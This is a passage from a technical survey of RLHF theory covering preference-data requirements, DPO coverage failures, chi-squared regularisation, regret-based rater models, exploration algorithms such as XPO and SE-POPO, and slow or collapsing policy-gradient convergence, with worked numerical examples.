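These numbers come from the bound, and nobody has measured data needs of this size. The proof assumes that every label is both as noisy and as uninformative as possible, but a comparison with a near-certain result has very little noise. When n is large and no gap exceeds 5, standard maximum likelihood theory replaces the factor of 1/γ² (about 22,600) with 1/γ (about 150). It's also easy to learn which of two answers is better when raters nearly always agree, even if the size of the gap remains unclear. The lower bound doesn't settle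 how much of this data is really needed, because its proof uses only problems with small rewards. The next section describes algorithms that remove the exponential term by choosing which comparisons to collect.

### Why DPO needs more coverage

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and co-workers introduced in 2023, dispenses with the separate reward model. It turns the formula for the regularised optimum around, so that any policy implies a reward:

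implied reward = β × log(policy's probability / starting probability) + β × log Z

DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and adjusts the policy to fit the comparisons. Z cancels because both answers in a pair share a prompt. If the implied reward were correct for every possible answer, DPO and standard RLHF would have the same solution.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that the two methods can produce different policies when the data do not cover every answer. Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never gives C, and that the regularised optimum is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A policy with 0.06 for A, 0.04 for B and 0.90 for C has the same DPO loss as this optimum, because the loss depends only on how the ratio of A to B has changed. Minimising the loss therefore does not prevent DPO from giving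 C a high probability. Song and colleagues show that this kind of failure is possible even when the implied rewards are almost exactly right for every answer the starting model gives.

In their theorem, the resulting policy scores minus infinity on the penalised objective because it gives an answer that had zero probability under the starting policy, which makes the KL penalty infinite. The true reward is bounded, so the loss of true reward is finite, though it can be as large as the bounds allow. The theorem shows only that such a policy can fit the data, not how often training finds one.

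DPO has a guarantee under global coverage, which requires that no policy make any answer more than C_glo times as likely as it is under the starting model. DPO's suboptimality on the penalised objective is then at most a constant times C_glo × √ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the implied rewards on the starting model's answers. This bound is very weak for a language model. With 10^500 possible answers, at least one has a starting probability of 10^−500 or less. A policy that always gave that answer would make it at least 10^500 times as likely, so C_glo must be at least 10^500.

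Online RLHF, as Song and colleagues use the term, fits a reward model to the same fixed comparisons, then samples new answers from the policy and scores them with the reward model, without new human labels. Sampling lets the algorithm compute the KL penalty on the answers the policy produces, including C. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the trained policy has a KL divergence of at most 2R/β from the starting model. The data then only need to cover policies within that distance. Developers can keep the scores bounded by clipping or normalising them.

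Song and colleagues tested this explanation by adding to DPO a KL penalty computed on freshly sampled answers, then comparing the new version with plain DPO on a summarisation task. GPT-4 preferred the summaries from a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with the new version to the reference summaries 50.5% of the time, compared with 44.4% for plain DPO. The penalty also reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. These are averages over three runs with small models from 2023, and the new version still did worse than published results for PPO.

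Training should sometimes move probability to answers outside the data. Song and colleagues discuss three answers with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), each starting with probability one third. Suppose raters see only the first two and prefer the second. If training raises the weight on the second feature by 2, the probabilities become 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The preferred answer loses probability, while the third answer, which nobody compared, gains it. If the reward is linear in the features, this shift is correct, because the third answer has even more of what the raters liked.

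### Small average errors and large losses

A reward model can be accurate on average and still misdirect the policy. Suppose the starting model gives a certain answer with probability one in a million, and the reward model overrates that answer by one point but is right about everything else. The root-mean-square error on the starting model's answers is 0.001. If the policy gives that answer 10% of the time, the reward model overstates the policy's expected reward by 0.1, which is a hundred times the root-mean-square error.

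Fluri, Lang and co-workers prove a general version in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). A low enough average error in the reward model guarantees low regret, their term for suboptimality, but how low the error must be depends on the data distribution. For any fixed error above zero, there is a data distribution on which a reward model can reach that error while the policy trained with that model has high regret. They find that similar problems persist with the kinds of penalty common in RLHF.

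The example shows why a KL penalty may not help enough. Raising the answer's probability from one in a million to 10% gives a KL divergence of only about 1.06, because the logarithm turns a factor of 100,000 into 11.5. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose a penalty without the logarithm. They subtract β times

C_π = the average, over the policy's answers, of (policy's probability / starting probability)

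Apart from a constant, C_π is the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the starting model. In the example, C_π is about 10,000, and the error grew by a factor of its square root, 100. In general, the reward model's error on the policy's expected reward is at most √C_π times its root-mean-square error on the starting model's answers, so penalizing C_π is a form of pessimism.

Zhu and colleagues had suggested that their analysis justifies the KL penalty in systems such as InstructGPT, because it keeps the policy near the data. Huang and colleagues think that KL is the wrong measure of distance for this purpose. If rewards lie between 0 and 2 and β is 0.25, the regularised optimum can multiply an answer's probability by almost 3,000. With chi-squared regularisation the limit is about 9, up to a constant factor. They also give an example in which no value of β works well for DPO, since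 every setting either allows overoptimisation or holds the policy too close to its starting point. (A later section covers measured overoptimisation.)

Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Where DPO has the logarithm of the probability ratio, χPO has the ratio plus its logarithm. With a suitable β, its suboptimality relative to any chosen policy π is at most a constant times

V × exp(2R) × √(C_π × log(|Π|/δ) / n)

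R is the upper limit of the true reward, V limits the differences between implied rewards, and |Π| is the number of policies that the network can represent. The bound assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the network can represent the optimum of the new objective. Choosing the best β requires knowing C_π for the policy one hopes to match, and Huang and colleagues don't know how to choose that β from the data. A default β can be set without knowing C_π, but the bound then contains C_π instead of √C_π.

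The guarantee is that the learned policy will be about as good as any policy that the data cover well, but the best policy may not be one of them. If a policy always gives one answer, and the starting model gives that answer with probability p, then C_π is 1/p and the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to 1/p. An excellent answer that the starting model gives once in a million attempts would need a million times as many comparisons as one that it always gives. Response coverage limits data coverage here because the starting model wrote the answers that the raters compared.

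### When the preference model is wrong

All these guarantees assume that raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the true reward in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, study one way this assumption can fail. When raters compare clips of behaviour, the usual model bases their choices on the total reward earned in each clip. Knox and colleagues think raters respond more to regret, the total reward that the decisions in a clip give up compared with the best possible ones. In one example, an agent loses a point for every step until it reaches a goal. Two two-step clips start from the same place and each earn −2, but the agent walks towards the goal in the first and away from it in the second. The regret is 0 for the first clip and 4 for the second. Raters would choose the first clip half the time under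 the usual model and 98% of the time under the regret model. Earlier work by Knox and co-workers found that regret fitted a set of human preferences better, although these were not preferences about text.

A developer who fits an ordinary reward model to regret-based choices learns the optimal advantage, which is the negative of each action's regret, instead of the reward. If the learner estimates the advantage without error, the optimal policies are the same as under the true reward. In every state the best action has an advantage of zero and all others are negative, so a policy that maximises total advantage takes the best action everywhere.

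Finite data leave an error that more comparisons of the same kind cannot remove. Adding a constant to the score of every step changes the totals of two clips of equal length by the same amount, so the predicted choice between them stays the same. The constant matters if the agent can decide when a task ends. In the example, a step away from the goal has an advantage of −2 and the step back has an advantage of 0. If the learned scores are all more than one point too high, each round trip has a positive total, and the agent maximizes its learned score by never reaching the goal. A large negative constant can make an agent stop when it should continue.

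In small simulated grid worlds, Knox and colleagues partly corrected the bias by including clips that run past the end of the task, where every further step earns zero. This pushed the best score in each state towards zero and improved the policies considerably.

When a chat model's whole answer is a single action, every episode has one step and the constant has no effect. If raters judge replies by regret, they have already taken later turns into account, so the reply with the highest score is also the best one for the conversation, even though each episode contains only one reply. Raters would need a good idea of how the conversation could continue, which is a lot to expect of them.

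An error in the preference model is therefore most serious when it changes which answer ranks first, as in the example from Casper and colleagues.

### From fixed features to a language model

The last layer of a real reward model computes a weighted sum of features, exactly as the linear model assumes. If a developer froze the rest of the network, the theorems of Zhu and colleagues would apply, provided that some weighted sum of those features equals the true reward. This condition is hard to meet. If the features do not distinguish a true claim from a plausible false one, no weights will give the true one a higher reward, and more comparisons won't help.

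Even then the bound is too loose to be much use for planning. Suppose there are 4,096 features, a common size for the last layer of a medium-sized language model, and 33,000 comparisons, one for each prompt in the data for InstructGPT's reward model. Then √(d/n) is 0.35. With LB = 1, dividing by γ gives 1.8, which must still be multiplied by C and Λ, yet rewards between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2. The real error may be much smaller. Zhu and colleagues expect the features of meaningful answers to vary in far fewer than d directions, and the proof depends mainly on the number of directions in the data.

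Developers usually train the whole network, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, so the features change along with the weights. When the reward is not linear in the network's parameters, the estimation bound of Zhu and colleagues has an extra term that depends on how sharply the reward function curves and does not shrink as n grows. They leave open whether a better proof could remove it. The true parameters still minimise the expected training loss, so the extra term may be a weakness of the proof. The pessimistic algorithm also relies on the lowest plausible reward, which nobody knows how to compute exactly for a large network.

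Huang and colleagues do not assume fixed features, but their bound contains the logarithm of the number of policies that the network can represent. For 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each, a simple count of the possible settings gives a logarithm of up to 78 billion, and the bound guarantees nothing until the number of comparisons exceeds that. Their coverage coefficient also does not account for generalisation. It is infinite for an answer that the starting model never gives, even though, with linear features, raters' comparisons of other answers can determine the reward of that answer, as they did for a4.

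A trained reward model presumably falls between these cases, because it generalises to new answers through features partly learned from the comparisons. This makes coverage hard to check. With fixed features, a developer can compute the coverage coefficient of any proposed policy from the list of compared answers, before collecting any ratings. When the features change during training, the coefficient changes too, and two answers that had similar features at the start may have very different ones by the end.

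## Theory: collecting comparisons during training

A developer who keeps collecting comparisons while the policy trains can start with poor data coverage, because raters will judge the answers the policy comes to favour as it changes. Atari agents benefited when feedback continued during training. Theorists have worked out how many comparisons this approach takes. They have also had to account for the work of finding answers worth judging, which doesn't arise with a fixed dataset.

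### Turning comparisons into rewards

In the most favourable results, learning from comparisons is hardly more difficult than learning from rewards. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) place an interface between the raters and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. The interface keeps a list of all the reward functions that fit the raters' choices so far. When the algorithm needs the reward for some behaviour and the listed functions roughly agree on it, the interface returns that value without consulting the raters. Otherwise, raters compare the behaviour many times with one fixed reference behaviour. The interface uses the share of comparisons the behaviour wins to estimate the difference in reward between the two, then removes the functions that no longer fit.

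The algorithm then needs no more trials than it would with the true reward. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons is at most a constant times

d² / (α² × g²)

Here d measures the complexity of the set of possible reward functions, and is roughly the number of features if the reward is linear. The largest reward error that the algorithm can tolerate is g, and α is the smallest slope of the curve that relates reward gaps to choice probabilities. The guarantee has three conditions:

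- The true reward is on the initial list.
- The learner knows the choice curve, and its slope never falls below α.
- The algorithm still finds a nearly optimal policy when every reward is wrong by up to g.

Wang and colleagues prove that the optimal policy can be impossible to identify without the second condition. Suppose a rater always picks the better result, so the curve is flat except for a jump in the middle. One policy always produces a middling result, and another produces the best or the worst with equal probability. The rater's choices show how the three results rank but not which policy has the higher expected reward. This is less of a problem for a chat model that treats each answer as one action, because the best answer is the one that ranks first. However, the regularised optimum depends on how far apart the answers' rewards are, which this rater's choices don't show.

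Wang and colleagues also cover preferences that no reward function can represent. In that case the goal is the von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. If three answers beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors, this policy gives each answer a third of the time. They find such policies by solving a two-player game with reinforcement learning.

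In *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024) ask for all the human feedback at once. Their algorithm first explores without any feedback and looks for pairs of behaviours whose features differ in ways that earlier pairs did not cover. Raters then judge all the pairs, and the algorithm fits a reward and optimises it. The number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best policy grows in proportion to

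κ² × d² × H⁵ / ε²

with further polynomial factors for the size of the features and weights. H is the number of steps in an episode. The proof assumes that the reward is linear in known features, that raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and that the learner can build an accurate model of how its actions change the environment. Language models meet the last condition automatically, because an action only adds text.

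Both bounds are polynomial in the number of features. But if raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, 1/α and κ grow exponentially with the range of the reward, as 1/γ does in the bounds for a fixed dataset. The claim of "little extra cost" therefore holds only when that range is narrow.

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that choosing the most informative pair of policies, as Zhan and colleagues do, is also computationally intractable, even in problems with small tables of states. They instead draw random reward weights near the current estimate, train a policy on them with an ordinary algorithm, and have raters compare its behaviour with that of the previous policy. After T rounds, the average loss per round is at most about √(κd³/T), ignoring logarithms. Their κ is also exponential in the reward range, but the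 bound grows only as √κ.

### Passive and active exploration

Most online training of language models uses passive exploration. In online DPO, the developer samples two answers from the current policy, collects a judgement of which is better, adds it to the data and fits the policy again. New kinds of answer appear only when random sampling produces them. In active exploration, the developer deliberately generates answers whose rewards are uncertain.

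The difference shows up in the number of judgements needed. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* by Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) restates two results from *Exploratory Preference Optimization*. They use a coverage ratio C, the largest factor by which the regularised optimum raises the probability of any answer above its starting probability. A low C means good response coverage. In the worst case, online DPO needs at least about

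min(C, exp(R/β))

judgements, where R is the highest possible reward. C can never exceed exp(R/β), so for any particular problem the minimum is just C.

XPO, the algorithm introduced in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, adds a bonus to the DPO loss and needs at most about

d² × log(1/δ) / ε²

judgements to come within ε of the regularised optimum with probability 1 − δ. C does not appear in this bound. With ten features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it comes to about 30,000 before constants, however rare the best answer is.

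The bonus works through optimism, the reverse of pessimism. Among the reward functions that fit the data about equally well, it favours the one with the highest achievable reward. The policy then produces answers that this function scores highly, and the feedback either confirms those scores or rules them out. Pessimism protects a learner that can collect no more data, whereas an optimistic learner can tolerate errors because new feedback will soon reveal them.

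Foster and colleagues state the XPO bound for a learner that receives a numerical reward for each answer. When the learner receives comparisons instead, the known bound for XPO also contains a factor exponential in the reward range.

### The cost of finding a rare answer

An algorithm that needs few judgements may still need an impractical amount of computation to find the answers to be judged. Foster and colleagues measure this computation by counting samples. In their model, the learner submits a prompt and a set of weights, and an oracle returns one answer from the corresponding policy and that answer's features. The learner has no information about the features of answers it has not sampled. Each policy has the form of the regularised optimum for a linear reward, as if only the last layer of the network were being trained.

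Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm in this model needs at least about min(C, exp(R/β)) samples, unless it collects feedback on at least an eighth of all possible answers. An algorithm can therefore learn from few judgements without good response coverage, but it needs good coverage to learn in a reasonable time. The proof uses a problem in which one hidden answer has a high reward. The learner can either guess weights that make this answer likely, which takes a number of attempts exponential in the number of features, or draw from the starting model until the answer appears.

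Suppose a good answer has a starting probability of one in a million and a reward of R, and all other answers have a reward of 0. The regularised optimum then depends only on R/β.

| R/β | Optimum's probability of the good answer | Coverage ratio C | Starting model's shortfall on the penalised objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.022 | 21,600 | 0.002R |
| 14 | 0.55 | 546,000 | 0.056R |
| 20 | 0.998 | 998,000 | 0.31R |

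At R/β = 20, the optimum nearly always gives the good answer, and C is close to one million, the average number of draws needed to see that answer once. At R/β = 10, C is only 21,600, because the penalty has made the goal much easier. A batch of 21,600 draws has about a 2% chance of containing the good answer, which is almost exactly how often the optimum gives it. The untrained model is already within 0.002R of this optimum, so it would satisfy a guarantee with ε = 0.01R but still earn almost none of the reward available to the best policy.

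The theorem is a little weaker than the short formula. In the full statement, R is 1 and the exponential term is exp(1/(2β)), the square root of exp(R/β). At R/β = 20, the theorem guarantees only that a learner needs at least about 22,000 samples, up to a constant, and this requires at least 8,000 features. In the example, though, a learner that can't tell the answers apart before sampling them does need about a million draws.

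XPO also has a computational problem. Its bonus makes the training objective non-convex, so gradient methods may settle on a poor solution. Foster and colleagues show a broader difficulty, which affects every algorithm that requests feedback only on answers sampled from policies of the standard form. This class of algorithms includes online DPO, XPO and any other method that finds its next policy by minimising a loss. If a common conjecture in complexity theory is true, no such algorithm can always keep both the number of judgements and the running time polynomial, even if the running time may also grow with exp(R/β). The proof builds a hard logic puzzle into the features, so that a policy almost always gives a useless answer unless its weights nearly solve the puzzle. Features learned from text may well make the problem easier.

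Foster and colleagues get round this obstacle with SpannerSampling, which filters samples from the starting model. It works in two phases:

1. It draws many pairs of answers from the starting model and requests rewards only for pairs whose features differ in a direction that earlier pairs do not cover. There are only so many directions, so the number of rewards stays small even when the number of draws is huge.
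2. It repeatedly fits a reward to the data and samples new answers for feedback. To sample, it draws from the starting model and accepts each answer with a probability that rises with its estimated reward. It ignores the estimate for any answer whose features the first phase did not cover, so a wild guess cannot dominate.

The number of rewards SpannerSampling needs does not depend on C. For ε below β, it is at most about R²d²/(βε), which improves on XPO's dependence on ε. The number of samples is at most about C × (R/β)² times the square of the number of rewards. In the million-to-one example, with R = 1, β = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and ten features (d = 10), these bounds come to 200,000 rewards and 1.6 × 10^19 samples, leaving out constants and logarithms. SpannerSampling is efficient only in the theoretical sense that the numbers of rewards and samples it needs are polynomial in C and the other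 quantities. Foster and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm or proof could lower the degree of the polynomial.

After training, each answer from the final policy still takes up to about C draws from the starting model. In the example at R/β = 20, that is about a million draws per answer.

Working token by token can help a great deal. If a good answer has 20 tokens and the starting model gives each correct next token a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about one in a million. But reaching the optimal policy never requires more than doubling the probability of any single token. Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm whose running time depends on this token-level ratio. It must be able to restart from any partial answer, and the features of a partial answer must indicate how promising it is. They present the algorithm as a proof of concept, and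 its dependence on all other parameters is worse.

These results are for numerical rewards, but Foster and colleagues say their main algorithms extend readily to comparisons. The lower bound on samples also applies to comparisons, because anyone with numerical rewards could use them to generate comparisons.

### Choosing a stronger opponent

The exponential dependence on the reward range remains. The XPO paper suggested that it might be unavoidable, but *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed how to avoid it. Its method changes what each new answer is compared with. A good answer and an excellent one both beat a much worse answer nearly every time, so those comparisons give little information about which of the two is better. When the new answer is compared with one of similar quality, an extra point of reward clearly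 changes its chance of winning.

Their algorithm, SE-POPO, trains the policy in stages. Within a stage, one answer in each comparison comes from the current policy and the other from a fixed opponent, which is the starting model in the first stage. The exploration bonus rewards a high predicted win rate against this opponent instead of a high predicted reward. The policy trained in each stage becomes the opponent in the next.

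Suppose the best answer's reward is 10 points higher than that of the starting model's answers. The best answer then wins 99.995% of comparisons with them, while an answer only 3 points better than them wins 95%. A policy that comes within five percentage points of the highest possible win rate must therefore gain about 3 points. The next stage uses that policy as the opponent and can gain another 3 points. After three stages, the opponent is about a point below the best answer, and a policy with a near-optimal win rate against it also has a near-optimal reward.

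Chen and colleagues use about as many stages as there are points in the reward range, R_max, and prove that the total number of comparisons needed is at most about

d × R_max⁷ × log(|𝓡|/δ) / ε²

where |𝓡| is the number of reward functions under consideration. The true reward must be one of them, and the main theorem also assumes that win probabilities are linear in d features of each pair. Suboptimality here means distance from the best policy with no penalty, which is why β has to shrink as the amount of data grows.

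The seventh power of R_max in SE-POPO's bound exceeds exp(2R_max), roughly the factor in the bound from Wang and colleagues, until R_max reaches about 6.6. At that reward gap, raters prefer the worse answer in about one comparison in 700. If we ignore constants, SE-POPO's bound is therefore an improvement mainly for questions on which raters almost never disagree, such as those with one correct solution. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes later work that also optimises win rates to avoid the exponential factor.

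The theorem assumes that the learner can optimise its objective at every step. SE-POPO finds its policies by minimising a loss, so it belongs to the class of methods for which Foster and colleagues found no general way to make computation fast.

### Coverage that improves between rounds

Online DPO often works better than offline DPO even without an exploration bonus. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation. Coverage changes after each round because the updated policy writes the next answers, whereas earlier analyses treated coverage as a fixed property of the starting model. If the first batch of comparisons is large enough, the new policy is closer to the regularised optimum, and its answers provide better information about that optimum. The next batch then reduces the error further.

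Kim and colleagues measure coverage by how much the features of answers vary. Their C is the smallest number such that, in every feature direction, C times the variance under the sampling policy is at least the variance under the optimal policy. After a round with batch size n, the squared error in the learned weights is at most proportional to C/n. C depends on the error in the weights before the round, and in the worst case it grows as exp(2 × error).

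If the error starts at 5 in this worst case, and each batch is just large enough for the first round to reduce the bound to 1, the second round reduces it to 0.018 and the third to 0.007. If all three batches had come from the starting model, the bound would be 0.58. But with batches one twenty-fifth as large, the bound stays at 5 after every round, so the theory doesn't guarantee any progress.

The full result compares the numbers of comparisons needed to bring the error down to ε. Apart from constants and some logarithms, with C now the worst value among policies within the starting distance B of the optimum, they are

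offline: C / ε²

online: the larger of B² / ε² and C × log(B/ε)

Offline learning multiplies the cost of poor coverage by the cost of precision. Online DPO still needs about C comparisons before it makes any progress, which agrees with the earlier lower bound, but after that it can reach high precision cheaply. The proof requires Bradley-Terry raters, bounded true rewards, a linear reward and an optimum whose answers vary along every feature. It also requires DPO to find the best fit in each round. (The next section discusses policy-gradient training, in which response coverage can collapse instead of improving.)

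Kim and colleagues also design a version that needs only two rounds and does not depend on C. Half of its comparisons come from a distribution computed in advance to cover all the features evenly. Computing this distribution means going through every prompt and every possible answer, so this version avoids the sampling bound only by assuming knowledge that a learner with 10^500 possible answers cannot have.

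The optimum must also stay the same from round to round. REBEL, a related method that fits differences in a reward model's scores, penalises distance from the previous round's policy instead of from the starting model. If each round finds its exact optimum, K rounds have the same effect as dividing β by K. Kim and colleagues regard this drift as a flaw because the policy eventually gives only the highest-scoring answer. This can lead to overoptimisation if the reward model is imperfect.

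### Results with language models

Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds with each of online DPO, XPO and SE-POPO, using a reward model to make the comparisons. They used the same reward model to judge the results in the first two columns below. The last column shows results on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a GPT-4 model to compare the answers with reference answers and adjusts for length.

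| Method | Win rate, held-out prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 72.4% | 91.3% | 36.1% |
| XPO | 73.0% | 91.8% | 38.2% |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 92.4% | 40.1% |

The order matches the theory, but the gaps are small. The starting model scored 10.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, so passive exploration accounts for most of the improvement. SE-POPO's lead is about one percentage point in the first two columns, although Chen and colleagues describe it as large. They do not report the spread over repeat runs. XPO and SE-POPO also gave answers about 4% longer, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the exploration bonus. To make SE-POPO faster, they left out the part of its bonus that requires fresh samples during training. They prove that the guarantee still holds without this part for small β, but suspect that it would have kept the answers shorter.

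Another of their experiments tests the choice of opponent more directly. They trained policies with online DPO, taking the second answer in each comparison from either the current policy or the starting model. After the third round, the win rates over the starting model were 91.2% and 89.4% respectively. The average rewards were much further apart, at −0.02 and −2.63. (The published table has these two rewards swapped, which contradicts both the main results and the accompanying text.) The policy trained on comparisons with the weak opponent thus learned to beat that opponent but did not get much better, as the theory predicts.

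Kim and colleagues tested online DPO without a bonus. On a summarisation task with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, its performance rose over five rounds, while offline DPO levelled off and then declined after its first pass through the data. Both results were averaged over five runs. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, whose AlpacaEval 2.0 score rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three rounds of online DPO, compared with 41.3% after three passes of offline DPO over a fixed dataset. REBEL peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. This decline was in the predicted direction but small enough to be chance.

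These experiments support the advice to collect new comparisons, but they don't test the claimed saving in data. The online runs received newly labelled answers in every round, while the offline runs reused their first batch, so on the summarisation task the online policy learned from five times as many comparisons. A test of the theorem would give both methods the same number of labels. A reward model supplied the labels in both papers, so neither shows how many human judgements online training would need. SpannerSampling and the two-round design remain theoretical proposals. A later section covers exploration bonuses on reasoning problems, where a program can check the answers.

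## Theory: whether policy gradients reach the best policy

Most of the guarantees above assume that the learner can find the best policy for its estimated reward. The Atari experiments cast some doubt on this assumption, since agents trained on the true reward scored below a human tester in five of nine games. We can isolate the loss from incomplete optimisation by assuming that the reward is correct and checking whether the optimiser finds the policy that maximises it.

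Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which raise the probability of sampled answers that score well. REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, is the simplest. PPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) build on it, mainly by reusing each batch of answers for several updates and by limiting how much an update can gain from changing an answer's probability.

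### The softmax gradient

Take a single prompt with a finite list of possible answers, and let the policy store a separate number θ, called a logit, for each answer. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

probability of answer i = exp(θ_i) / (sum of exp(θ) over all answers)

Now raise the logit of answer i by a tiny amount h. If its probability is p_i, that probability rises by h × p_i × (1 − p_i), and the probability of every other answer j falls by h × p_i × p_j. Adding up the effects on the average reward gives h × p_i × (reward of i − average reward), so

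gradient for answer i = probability of i × (reward of i − average reward)

Gradient ascent repeatedly adds a small multiple of this gradient, set by the learning rate, to each logit. This raises the logits of answers that beat the average and lowers the others. Most of the problems in this section arise because the gradient for each answer includes that answer's probability as a factor, so the logit of an excellent answer hardly rises if the policy rarely gives it.

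### Convergence without a deadline

The average reward is not a concave function of the logits and can have long, nearly flat stretches far below the maximum, so the standard theory of gradient ascent does not guarantee that it reaches the maximum. Alekh Agarwal, Kakade and co-workers proved in 2021 that softmax policy gradient with a small constant learning rate still converges to the optimal policy as the number of steps goes to infinity (as stated in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, 2023). The theorem applies to a table with one logit for every action in every state, and it requires exact gradients and a starting distribution that includes every state.

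Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, added a rate by proving that suboptimality falls in proportion to 1/t after t steps. The constant in this rate matters a great deal. Let c be the lowest probability that the policy gives to the best action at any point during training. Apart from other factors that depend on the problem, the bound on the number of steps needed to come within ε of the optimum is

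1 / (c² × ε)

Nobody can compute c in advance, because it depends on the path that training takes.

The wait can be absurdly long. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a problem with at most three actions per state and rewards between −1 and 1. Training starts from a policy that chooses all actions equally often, and every gradient is exact. To bring the average suboptimality below 0.07, the method needs at least about

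(number of states)^(2^(a / (1 − γ)))

steps, divided by the learning rate, where a is a constant and the discount factor γ is above 0.96.

The states in this problem form a chain, and the best action in each state becomes clear only after the policy has nearly settled in the states learned before it. The time needed to learn each state is at least about the time needed for the state two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. If one state takes 1,000 steps, the states two, four and six places later take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. Standard RLHF treats a whole answer as one action, so it has no such chain. The result is more worrying for agents that take many actions before they receive a reward, although nobody has shown that their tasks resemble this construction.

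Theorists know two ways to avoid the slow stretches. Agarwal and co-workers penalised probabilities close to zero and obtained a polynomial bound on the number of updates, but it grows with the square of the number of actions, so it is useless for a model with 10^500 possible answers. The natural policy gradient, on which PPO is loosely based, has a bound that does not depend on the number of states or actions. For a single prompt, it changes each answer's logit by the learning rate times (reward − average reward), without multiplying by the answer's probability. But an exact update requires the reward of every answer, including those that the policy almost never gives.

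### Reward can rise while the best answer becomes rarer

Plain policy gradient can run into difficulty with just three answers.

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Reward − average | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 1 | 0.275 | 0.014 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.175 | 0.131 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | −0.725 | −0.145 |

The average reward is 0.725. A has the largest advantage over that average, but B's gradient is nearly ten times as large as A's because the policy produces B fifteen times as often.

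Under gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, the average reward rises at a rate equal to the sum of the squared gradients, which is 0.038. The logarithm of A's probability changes at a rate equal to A's gradient minus the average gradient over the policy's answers, which is 0.014 − 0.070 = −0.056. Training therefore raises the average reward while making the best answer, A, less likely, because most of the probability taken from C goes to B.

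If the flow continues, A's probability drops to about 1/70 before it recovers. By then the average reward is almost 0.9 and C's probability is close to zero. B is no longer better than average, so A starts to gain on it. Since c is now 1/70 instead of 1/20, the bound on the number of steps is about twelve times as large as the one calculated from the starting model.

### Coverage collapse

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that response coverage can deteriorate far more than this, becoming exponentially worse even when the starting model is good. They measure coverage by C, which here is the average number of draws needed to see an optimal answer.

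For any tolerance ε up to 1/64, they construct a problem with one prompt. The best answer has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1/6. A runner-up has a reward of 1 − 3ε and a starting probability of 1/3. At least 1/ε bad answers, all with a reward of 0, share the remaining probability of 1/2. C is therefore 6 at the start. Best-of-N, which draws N answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest reward, would find the best answer 99% of the time with N = 26.

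REINFORCE takes much longer to make the policy itself that good. Suppose that it uses exact gradients, a learning rate α of at most 1/5, and a KL penalty of any weight or none. If the policy eventually comes within ε of the best reward and stays there, then at some earlier step

C > exp(1 / (4√ε)) / 7

and the total number of steps is at least

exp(1 / (4√ε)) / (630 × α × √ε)

The average reward rises while coverage collapses, so a learning curve would look normal until it flattened. Because the best answer is by then extremely rare, its gradient is tiny, and training needs a very long time to restore its probability.

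At the highest permitted learning rate, the theorem gives these minimum values:

| Tolerance ε | C at its worst | Steps | Steps without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 1 | 17 |
| 0.001 | 390 | 680 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 0.0001 | 10^10 | 6 × 10^10 | about 10^270 |

The first row gives almost no information, since C is already 6 at the start. The theorem becomes alarming only at very small tolerances, where little reward is at stake. A policy that always gives the runner-up loses only 3ε, so it earns 0.997 at ε = 0.001. The theorem is therefore evidence against the strong reading of the presumption, which requires training to close any remaining gap, but hardly any evidence against the weak reading.

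A KL penalty pulls the policy toward a starting model with good coverage, which could help, but a heavy penalty also keeps the policy away from the optimum. To keep suboptimality to at most ε in this problem, β can be at most about 2.2ε. At ε = 0.001, a thousandfold fall in an answer's probability then raises its penalized reward by only 0.015, and the gradient multiplies that increase by the answer's small probability.

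Huang and colleagues also ran a milder version, with a reward of 0.8 for the runner-up and a starting probability of 1/16 for the best answer. REINFORCE with a KL penalty first reached an average reward of 0.99 after 7,364 steps, most of them on a plateau. They chose these numbers to make the collapse easy to see. They expect it to occur in practical training too, because their construction is so simple, but they report no experiment on a language model.

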